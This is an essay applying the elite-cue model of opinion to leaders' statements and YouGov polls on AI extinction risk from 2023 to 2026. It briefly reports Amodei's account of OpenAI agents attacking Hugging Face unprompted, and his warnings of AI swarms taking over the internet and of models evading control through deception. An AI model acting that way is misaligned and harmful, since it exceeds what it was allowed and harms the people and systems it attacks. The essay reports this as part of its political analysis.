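# Elite cue shifts and public concern about AI catastrophe

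## How leaders' signals are thought to change public opinion

According to the elite-cue model in political science, most people judge distant or technical issues by the signals of leaders they trust, because few have the time or training to study those issues themselves. Applied to artificial intelligence, the model suggests that public worry about an AI catastrophe rose in 2023, when executives and politicians warned of extinction, and weakened in 2025, when leaders such as US Vice President J.D. Vance promoted faster development. The polls only partly fit this explanation. Testing whether people's worries follow what leaders say requires a fairly exact account of how a leader's words could affect someone's answer to a pollster.

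In this literature, an elite is a person or body whose public statements reach many people and carry authority. For AI, that mainly means politicians, AI executives and prominent scientists. An elite cue is a signal from an elite about what to think of an issue, which people can use without studying it themselves. A senator gives a cue by calling fears of AI overblown, and so does a famous computer scientist by signing a statement about extinction. A cue shift is a change in the direction, volume or unity of the cues on an issue. AI catastrophe means human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI, not harms such as job loss or deepfakes.

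Concern is how worried survey respondents say they are about a risk, and salience is how highly they rank it among the issues that matter to them. Someone can tell a pollster that AI may well end humanity and still vote based on grocery prices. A leader's speech could therefore change concern without changing salience.

### From a speech to a survey answer

The standard version of the model comes from the political scientist John Zaller. His *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argued that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead form an answer when asked, using whatever ideas come to mind most easily. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people receive messages, accept some of them, and answer surveys from a sample of what they have accepted. The model remains in use, and *A Formal Theory of Public Opinion* (Diermeier and Schnabel, 2025) built a full mathematical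 theory on it.

The model's basic unit is the consideration, which Zaller defined in the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (1992) as any reason that might tip a person toward one side of a political issue. Examples are "the people who build AI are frightened of it" and "they said the same about nuclear power."

Magazinnik (2020), in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, quotes Zaller's four axioms about what happens to considerations. Under the reception axiom, the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people tend to reject arguments that clash with their predispositions (their values and party loyalties), but only if they know enough to notice the clash. For example, a conservative may accept a call for licensing AI developers, but will probably discount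 it if they know that it comes from the other party and implies a new federal agency. The remaining two axioms concern how people answer surveys. People retrieve recent considerations more quickly than old ones, and they answer by averaging over the ones that come to mind.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a person holds three worrying considerations about AI and two reassuring ones, all equally easy to recall, and answers from one drawn at random. The chance of a worried answer is 60%. If a speech adds one more reassuring consideration, the chance drops to 50%, though the person has not undergone anything like a conversion. Zaller's chapter *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992) treats attitude change as nothing more than a new balance of considerations, which lastingly changes the odds of each answer.

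A message can also change people's survey answers without persuading them, by reminding them of a worry they already had. The change lasts until something else displaces that worry. A burst of news about extinction could therefore raise concern for some months without much changing the underlying considerations people hold.

### The core formula

For a message to change an opinion, a person must receive it and then accept it. The probability of change is the product of the two steps:

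P(change) = P(receiving the message) × P(accepting it, once received)

Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, credited the two-step idea to past research and extended it to two opposing messages.

Suppose Party A's leaders begin to say that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated. Using invented numbers, if 40% of 1,000 party supporters hear the cue and 25% of those who hear it accept it, 100 people become less worried (0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10). The other 900 do not change their views, 600 because they never heard the cue and 300 because they heard it but did not accept it. A pollster cannot tell these two groups apart without asking what they had heard.

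People with more political awareness, meaning those who follow politics more closely and know more about it, hear more political messages. They also recognize more easily when a message comes from the opposing side, so they accept a smaller share of the messages they hear that conflict with their political leanings. Suppose that such a message reaches 10% of the least aware, 50% of the middle group and 90% of the most aware, and that 80%, 50% and 10% of those who hear it accept it. It then persuades 8% of the least aware, 25% of the middle group and 9% of the most aware. The middle group moves most because its members pay enough attention to hear the message but too little to see why they might object.

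That hump in the middle is only one possible pattern. In Zaller's chapter *Tests of the one-message model* (1992), which pattern appears depends on the intensity of the message and the familiarity of the issue. If the message is intense enough to reach 60% of the least aware, their figure rises from 8% to 48% and they become the group most likely to change their opinions. If nothing marks the message as partisan, the most aware have no reason to resist it, so they change the most. This flexibility makes the model realistic but harder to test.

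### United and divided leaders

When leaders of all parties send the same cue, nobody gets a signal to resist it. Zaller named the result the mainstream effect, and the usual example is President Nixon's introduction of wage and price controls in 1971. With inflation near 7%, Nixon announced the controls on television, reversing his administration's policy, and commentators across the spectrum praised the decision. A survey of political activists was under way at the time. As Zaller recounts in *The mainstream and polarization effects* (1992), support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Support among Democratic activists barely changed, since most already favoured controls. Among the public as a whole, support rose by about 10 points over the following weeks.

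The formula roughly predicts the gap between the activists' 45-point shift and the public's 10, since activists hear nearly everything their president says. But this case favors the model, because Nixon announced an action against a problem that people met every week in the shops. Part of the public's shift may reflect approval that someone was finally acting. A speech about a hypothetical risk offers neither a familiar problem nor an action to approve of.

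When leaders are divided, the public divides too, a pattern Zaller called polarization. People hear both in-party cues, from their own party's leaders, and out-party cues, from the opposing party's leaders, but accept in-party cues far more readily. The most politically aware partisans end up furthest apart because they know best which party each cue comes from.

In the invented example, Party A's leaders offer reassurance while Party B's leaders warn of catastrophe. The warning also reaches 40% of Party A's 1,000 supporters, but only 5% of those who hear it accept it, so 20 people move toward worry. Another 100 move toward reassurance, so Party A's net shift is 80 people, or 8 points, toward reassurance. (If a few people accept both messages and don't move, both counts fall equally and the net shift is the same.) If Party B also has 1,000 supporters and the mirror image of these numbers,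 it shifts 8 points toward worry. The gap between the parties then widens by 16 points, while the national average stays the same. If both parties' leaders had offered reassurance, and 25% of those who heard it in each party had accepted it, the national average would have shifted 10 points toward reassurance with no new gap between the parties.

National opinion can therefore stay flat even when leaders' cues have strong effects, provided the leaders disagree. In practice, the opposing cues are rarely equally strong. Zaller's chapter *Two-sided information flows* (1992) deals mostly with cases where a weaker message partly offsets a dominant one, as when a few Republican senators defended President Reagan during the Iran–Contra scandal and may have limited the damage to his approval ratings.

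Well-informed liberals and conservatives might polarize without cues from leaders, by reasoning from different values to opposite conclusions. Zaller's best evidence against this explanation comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, argued that independent reasoning does not easily explain why two groups with the same values moved in opposite directions at the same time. The flow of messages does, because the pro-war message was prominent enough to reach the moderately informed, while only the most attentive picked up the new antiwar message. Zaller also notes that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit very important in 2007, under a Republican president, but less likely in 2011,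 under a Democratic one. The differences were largest among the best informed, who presumably had not all changed their economic views through independent reasoning.

### Information and loyalty

The formula does not explain why people accept a cue. One reason is information. A person who cannot judge whether advanced AI is dangerous may treat the opinion of someone who can as evidence. Another reason is loyalty, because holding a group's views is part of belonging to it. Social psychologists have called these informational and normative influence since the 1950s. *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) describes later theories as converging on three motives, with the normative motive split into keeping good relations with others and keeping a coherent and favourable view of oneself.

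The two reasons for following cues have different implications for AI. If people follow cues for information, they should listen to whoever seems to know the subject, regardless of party, so a scientist should influence them more than a senator. If they follow cues out of loyalty, the senator should have more influence. Loyalty can also lead to out-party backlash, in which people move away from a position because the opposing party's leaders hold it. The basic formula can't account for backlash because it multiplies two probabilities, and the product can't be negative, so an unwelcome cue can at worst have no effect.

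Opinions that people adopt out of loyalty may also be shallow. Zaller's reassessment draws on work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found strong evidence that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues, but little sign that they then vote based on those positions. If partisans repeat a leader's line on AI risk, polls might show a change in concern without any change in the issue's salience.

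The information route depends on people's ability to decide whom to believe. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out the conditions for this in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, and *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the argument. In their model, a listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who is free to lie, calls one of them better or worse. The listener does not know whether the speaker wants the same outcome or knows anything useful. Lupia and McCubbins proved that the listener can sensibly rely on the speaker only if the listener thinks it more likely than not that they share an interest, and sees at least some chance that the speaker has relevant knowledge. These are minimum requirements, and a listener with a firm prior view needs more than the minimum before a speaker can change the choice.

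Both conditions depend on how the audience perceives the speaker, so a confident fraud can meet them as well as an honest expert if the audience misjudges the fraud. People choose well only when their perceptions are correct. Outside forces can substitute for trust in the speaker's character: a real chance that someone will check the claim, a penalty for lying, or a visible sacrifice required to speak at all.

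Lupia and McCubbins tested this idea in a telephone survey of 1,464 people. Interviewers told most of them that a talk-show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on new prisons. A fifth were not told about any host. Interviewers then asked how much the host knew about the issue and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia concludes that a host's influence came fundamentally from people's belief that they agreed with him and that he knew about the issue, and that shared ideology mattered because it led people to believe these things.

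AI executives and party leaders, the two leading kinds of AI elite, are weak on different parts of this test. Executives plainly have the knowledge, but they sell the product, so listeners may doubt that they share a common interest. Party leaders' followers trust them to share their interests, but these leaders usually have no special knowledge of machine learning.

### Why a new and technical risk should be open to cues

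The model seems to fit AI catastrophe almost ideally. Many people now use AI, but nobody has lived through a catastrophe caused by it, and people learn little about the odds of one from ordinary chatbot use. Their beliefs about the risk come mostly from other people.

If each consideration a person holds is equally likely to determine their answer, someone with one worrying and one reassuring consideration has a 50% chance of giving a worried answer. A single new reassurance cuts that to 33%. For someone with ten of each, it cuts the chance only to about 48%. New messages can therefore easily change the answers of people who have thought little about a subject, and later messages can easily change them back.

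Partisans should also put up little resistance to cues early on, because to reject a message as alien to their side they need to know what their side thinks, and on a new issue the parties may not have decided. Research on war also suggests that timing matters. Baum and Groeling (2010) argue in *Reality Asserts Itself* that leaders, especially the president, know much more than the public at the start of a conflict, so the public's picture of reality is very elastic at first and becomes less so as events unfold and people learn more. If AI follows this pattern, cues should have influenced opinion more in 2023 than they do now. Studies of climate change offer a closer precedent, since that risk is also slow and technical.

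However, one test on a new and technical issue supported only part of Zaller's version. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, studied the 1988 Canadian election, which turned on a proposed free trade agreement with the United States that the Conservatives supported and the two main opposition parties opposed. Interviewers questioned 3,609 voters over the 47-day campaign, about 80 a day, so the researchers could track changes in opinion. Reception worked as Zaller had said. Among the most aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. Acceptance did not work as he had said, because among voters who had received the messages, the aware were no better than the unaware at matching their opinion to their predispositions. Those predisposed against the deal moved strongly against it during the campaign, and the least aware of them moved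 slightly more than the most aware.

This result weakens the claim about awareness more than the broader idea that people follow leaders, since voters did largely end up on their own side's position. It may also be peculiar to a fierce single-issue campaign, in which even inattentive voters learned what the agreement meant for people like them. AI risk has had no comparable campaign. But Dobrzynska and Blais anticipated the defence that the campaign was unusual. They objected that the predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is, and there is no agreed way to measure either, so a defender can choose values afterwards to fit almost any outcome.

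### What would count against the model

Researchers can also protect the model from contrary evidence by choosing which elites count. Before the Iraq War, few leading American politicians spoke against an invasion, yet many Democrats opposed it. In a debate on the political-science site Good Authority, one side attributed this opposition to the widely reported objections of foreign leaders. That explanation may be right, but the model can't be disproved if any prominent voice anywhere can count as the cue. For a fair test, researchers have to name the elites and record what they said before anyone looks at the polls.

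The simplest way to test whether leaders changed public opinion is to check which moved first. Public concern that changes before leaders' signals do cannot be a response to them. Leaders moving first is weaker evidence of their influence than it looks, because Zaller now accepts that politicians choose their cues partly by guessing what the public will want. A leader may therefore only be the first to voice a change already under way.

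A sharper test compares people who heard the cues with people who did not. If cues cause the change, those who heard them should move more. A rise or fall of the same size among people who never heard the statements would suggest another cause, such as news of accidents or experience at work. Republicans who grow more worried while Republican leaders reassure them are doing the opposite of what in-party cues should produce. So are people of both parties who ask for more regulation because the government is deregulating, which researchers call a thermostatic response. If supporters of both parties respond alike to the same message, that would count against the idea of partisan resistance. Coppock (2016) raised this possibility with 20 survey experiments in which people of all ideological positions moved slightly toward the information they read.

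The absence of a visible change is harder to interpret. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by about four points through sampling error alone, so a weak cue effect could go undetected. When leaders are divided, the national average may not show the effect at all. The strongest evidence against the model would be unchanged opinion among people who had heard leaders of both parties send the same message prominently for months.

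## What politicians and AI executives said about catastrophe, 2023 to 2026

Testing the model on AI catastrophe requires a record of what leaders said, which effectively begins in 2023. Before then, the American parties had not taken sides even on AI in general. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support for AI policy in both parties, partly because no established party cues existed. However, only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, and they studied only laws that passed, so they missed the fights that killed other bills.

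### 2023: warnings with little political opposition

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter to all AI laboratories. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI.

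The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not call for a slowdown in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

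On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Altman said that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied by talking about jobs. Viewers heard Altman clearly ask for regulation but describe the danger rather vaguely.

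On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Musk did not sign, and hardly any serving politicians did, though Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was an exception.

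Governments responded in milder terms in the autumn. President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Its definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control through deception, but the order did not mention extinction. Two days later Britain opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

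The leaders at Bletchley did not all stress that danger. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and host, had said the week before that people need not lose sleep over losing control of AI. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, argued in London that everyday harms, such as a faulty algorithm that cuts off someone's health coverage, are existential for the people who suffer them. Still, politicians and AI developers were willing in 2023 to show shared concern in public. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reprinted a group photograph from the summit that shows Harris and Sunak with Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Bengio.

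The dissent that year came from technologists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of an AI takeover ridiculous, and the investor Marc Andreessen published a long essay against them. No leading American politician campaigned on that view. This situation fairly closely matches the conditions for Zaller's mainstream effect, except that most politicians were quiet rather than united.

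Politicians began to divide in 2024. The Republican platform that July promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, calling it dangerous to innovation. The party did not yet deny the danger of AI, but its voters now had a party position against Biden's policy, months before the Vance speech usually cited as the start of the split. Democrats were also divided. In September, Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a state bill on catastrophic AI risks that Nancy Pelosi had opposed and Musk had supported.

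### What Vance said in Paris

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. On 11 February, Vance made the administration's best-known statement on AI safety at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley summit. He was addressing heads of government and technology executives, not American voters.

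Vance began by saying "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" and that he was there to talk about opportunity, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also predicted that AI would never replace human beings, referring to workers.

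The dangers Vance described were ones that people create: censorship, ideological bias, and authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. He did not discuss extinction or loss of control, or say that an AI catastrophe was impossible or unlikely. Near the end he added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", a caveat quoted in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025). His point was about priorities, so a listener could accept the whole speech and still think that AI might end humanity.

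Vance said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This gave people with no view of AI a new reason to distrust any warning from Altman or Amodei, and they could accept it without forming an opinion about the technology. Other Republicans have used the argument ever since.

Reactions to Vance's speech were mixed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as a safety issue. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI's future. Vance declined to sign the summit's joint statement. Amodei called the summit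 a missed opportunity because participants had paid too little attention to the risks.

Vance was not alone in shifting the subject away from safety. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the summits were becoming "less and less about safety". The host, President Macron of France, had built the event around innovation and investment, and Vance endorsed his emphasis on opportunity, according to University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. The two leaders disagreed much more about regulation than about whether to be optimistic about AI.

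### The rest of 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Republican who opposes heavy regulation. Altman, who had asked for a licensing agency two years earlier, now said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership. The hearings had different subjects, which explains some of the contrast, but Altman had changed his position on licensing, though he did not retract the extinction statement.

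The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Its main aims were to remove rules, build data centers and power plants, and export American technology, because the administration considered AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy". Under the plan, agencies were also to test advanced models for national-security dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to fund research into understanding and controlling AI systems. These passages showed that the administration took some severe risks seriously, but most Americans will never have read them.

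Several prominent Republicans meanwhile sent cues in the other direction. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Senators had many reasons for the vote, so the margin is weak evidence of a mass rebellion against acceleration. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Others objected to Washington overriding the states. The vote was therefore a nearly unanimous cue about regulation but a weak one about catastrophe.

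Hawley was more direct, and in September he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal program that would evaluate advanced AI systems for risks including loss of control. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had campaigned on his show against the ban on state laws. In October he went further and signed a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, again organized by the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

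Bengio and Hinton signed too, as did Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, a senior adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden. No head of a leading AI company signed. In 2023, executives had given the extinction statement much of its authority. By late 2025, the most prominent joint warning came from scientists, celebrities and political figures from both parties, who demanded that the executives stop. A Bannon listener who rejects anything from Silicon Valley could therefore have accepted it.

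### The executives' call to slow down

Amodei published another long essay warning about AI in early 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its account of the dangers. The White House still opposed new oversight. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September that American officials would press the G20 countries not to create new bodies to govern AI.

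Warnings then increased very quickly. An Anthropic employee publicly resigned and warned of possible doom, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, called this the week the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness". On Saturday 12 September, four of the best-known people in the industry backed slower development within nine hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and Musk quoted it an hour later and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m.

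Berkowitz also wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. The other three men had also gone on record that year, by signing the extinction statement. The heads of the leading laboratories now wanted to slow their own work, which was new.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly that summer, he wrote, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to come if AI grew more powerful without safeguards. His plan had three steps:

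- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast. The disaster in his essay, a hijacked internet, would be enormous but fall well short of extinction. Much of the public argument that followed was still about extinction. The Anthropic researcher's estimate of about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade was easier to repeat than a plan for embedded evaluators.

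Other executives disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for AI, called the risks overblown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that what Amodei was arguing for would concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made the argument Vance had made in Paris, but more bluntly. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to win rules that favor the leading companies.

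### Trump's "hoax" and the Republican reply

Trump's first response was fairly mild. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September that he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, but did not oppose some guardrails.

The next day Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail it needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. He also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the crowd over the speaker that the robots would not take over.

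Trump went well beyond Vance, who in Paris had questioned the motives of people who asked for safety rules. Trump denied the danger itself, and he marked the issue as partisan by accusing Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump put AI fears in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. This gave Republicans with no opinion about AI a familiar way to classify those fears.

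Vance's and Trump's arguments are hard to reconcile. Vance had suggested that big companies ask for regulation because it protects them. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would ruin the companies, their leaders can't be asking for them out of simple self-interest.

Basu described Trump as an accelerationist from the start, which is true of his policy in office. But in February 2024 Trump had told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", apparently referring to deepfakes. He had seldom spoken about AI catastrophe.

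More than a dozen Republican lawmakers broke with the president and told the news network MS NOW that they took AI risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the ban on state AI laws. John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI could become something like an independent species. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America", a judgement about voters rather than about whether the president was wrong.

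A dozen or so Republicans is a small share of the roughly 270 in Congress, and reporters' interviews are not a random sample. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by saying the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported a few days later that other Republicans dismissed the warnings outright as a grab for money. Even the White House was divided over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Citing Politico, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) reported that by early October Hawley's "populist push" against AI was exposing a split in the party.

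Some of the Republicans who broke with Trump worried about AI escaping human control, while others said only that Congress should not be cavalier. Both groups count as rejecting the word "hoax", but they gave their voters quite different reasons to worry.

### What changed by November

Trump softened his tone in the autumn. On 9 November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported on his interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*. The interviewer asked whether the United States should accept AI's dangers to stay ahead of China. Trump answered that the dangers were manageable and that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, as long as these did not leave the country a distant second, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report. He did not specify the safeguards.

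On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), drawing on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the same sentence with "globalist regulation".

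If Trump said "robust", he was ruling out strong rules at home ten days after inviting Democrats to help write safeguards. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting only international control, which he had always opposed, and this is consistent with his invitation to Democrats. "Globalist" seems more likely because it suits a speech to foreign leaders, and because Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), also refers to global regulation.

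Trump's position changed less than a comparison of "hoax" with "bad elements" suggests. He had already accepted some guardrails on 13 September, so by November he had mostly returned to his position from the day before the posts. He never said that AI could destroy humanity, and "bad elements" is vague. Supporters who pay moderate attention to politics probably also found "hoax" easier to remember.

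The executives' warnings continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, since developers and governments can change the odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, listed the five principles for legislation that followed, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, complained that Amodei always feels obliged to open with AI's great potential. This matters for the cue model because a casual reader can take either hope or alarm from such an essay.

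### Reversal or split

The 2025 record looks more like a split among leaders than a reversal of their views. The biggest change came in the White House, the country's most prominent platform, where the election replaced Biden and Harris with Trump and Vance, who had signed none of the 2023 warnings. Biden and Harris had not started reassuring people about AI. Among the main figures who had warned in 2023, only Altman clearly reversed his position, and he did so on licensing without denying the danger. Bengio signed all three major public statements, and Hawley pressed for oversight throughout.

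Executives were divided in much the same way in 2026 as in 2023. The four who called for slower development had each signed at least one of the two 2023 warnings, while Zuckerberg and Huang had signed neither. Politicians' positions changed more. In 2023 hardly any Republican leader had a known position on AI catastrophe, but by September 2026 the president and more than a dozen Republican lawmakers were contradicting each other about it.

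These details change what the elite-cue model predicts. If every leader had turned from warning to reassurance in 2025, concern should have fallen among people of all parties. A split between the White House and other leaders should have changed Republicans' views more than Democrats', and only among Republicans who had not been listening to Hawley or Bannon. The prediction for Republicans is even less clear after September 2026, because they were hearing opposite messages from their own side. The timing is also more complicated than a shift from warnings in 2023 to acceleration in 2025, because the Republican platform came in 2024 and the loudest warnings from executives came in 2026.

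Nobody seems to have published a count of elite statements about catastrophe specifically over these years, so it is unclear whether the balance of cues shifted as much as these famous examples suggest. Jacobson and colleagues report that state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022, but a bill on insurance pricing or self-driving cars is not a cue about extinction. MS NOW's count of a dozen Republicans covers a single week and has no counterpart from 2023 or 2025 for comparison.

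To produce a proper count, researchers would need to collect everything a fixed list of leaders said about AI and have coders mark each statement as warning, reassurance or neither. They would also need to weight statements by audience, since a post by the president reaches far more people than testimony to a subcommittee. Some statements would be hard to code. In his 2025 testimony, Altman argued against licensing, which might count as neither a warning nor a reassurance. Vance's speech in Paris, the usual example of the turn toward acceleration, might also count as neither, because he never said that the danger was unreal.

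## Whether public concern about AI catastrophe fell

The claim that leaders' reassurance weakened concern in 2025 depends on concern having fallen that year. Checking this requires a question that a pollster has asked similar samples in the same words over several years, and few such questions exist. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at a single point in time. The two recurring series it uses, both from YouGov, cover automation at work and whether robots will surpass human intelligence. The best American record on catastrophe is YouGov's question about human extinction, which it has asked at least nine times since April 2023.

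### The extinction question

YouGov asked adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". The usual headline figure combines those who were very concerned and somewhat concerned. On 3 April 2023, 12 days after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, it was 46% of 20,810 adults, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The table shows the national totals through April 2026 and, for the later surveys, how many people expected AI's effects on society to be negative.

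| Survey dates | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | – |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Polls from 2024 show that the nine-point gap between April 2023 and March 2025 was not a response to the new administration. YouGov (2024) found 39% concerned in March 2024, when Biden was president, four months before the Republican platform and almost eleven months before Vance's speech in Paris. The lowest figure, 36%, came from a survey that YouGov finished seven weeks before Trump took office and ten weeks before the speech. Trump's election victory, three weeks before that survey began, might explain part of the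 drop from 39% to 36%, but three points is well within sampling error.

Concern did not fall further after the speech. It was 37% in March 2025, and by the end of June YouGov (2025) recorded 43%. Each of these surveys has a margin of error of about four points, so two of them must differ by nearly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The six-point rise that spring only just exceeds that threshold. The seven-point drop between April 2023 and March 2024 is even less likely to be due to chance, because the first April sample was large enough to add almost no error.

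The series can't show whether the warnings of 2023 initially raised concern, because its first poll came after the pause letter. Repeated polls in Britain did record a rise that year. The extinction statement, Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit all came after the April polls. If these events had a large and lasting effect, concern should have been higher in November, but YouGov found it slightly lower than in April, at 43%.

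The decline looks even earlier when "not sure" answers are excluded. About 13% of people were unsure in April 2023, 11% that November, 17% in March 2024 and 18% in April 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 48% in November 2023, 47% in March 2024 and 54% in April 2026. By this measure, most of the drop between April 2023 and March 2024 had happened by November, within three weeks of the Bletchley summit and before any prominent American politician was campaigning against the warnings. One poll is weak evidence for so exact a date, but the decline clearly began well before the White House changed its message.

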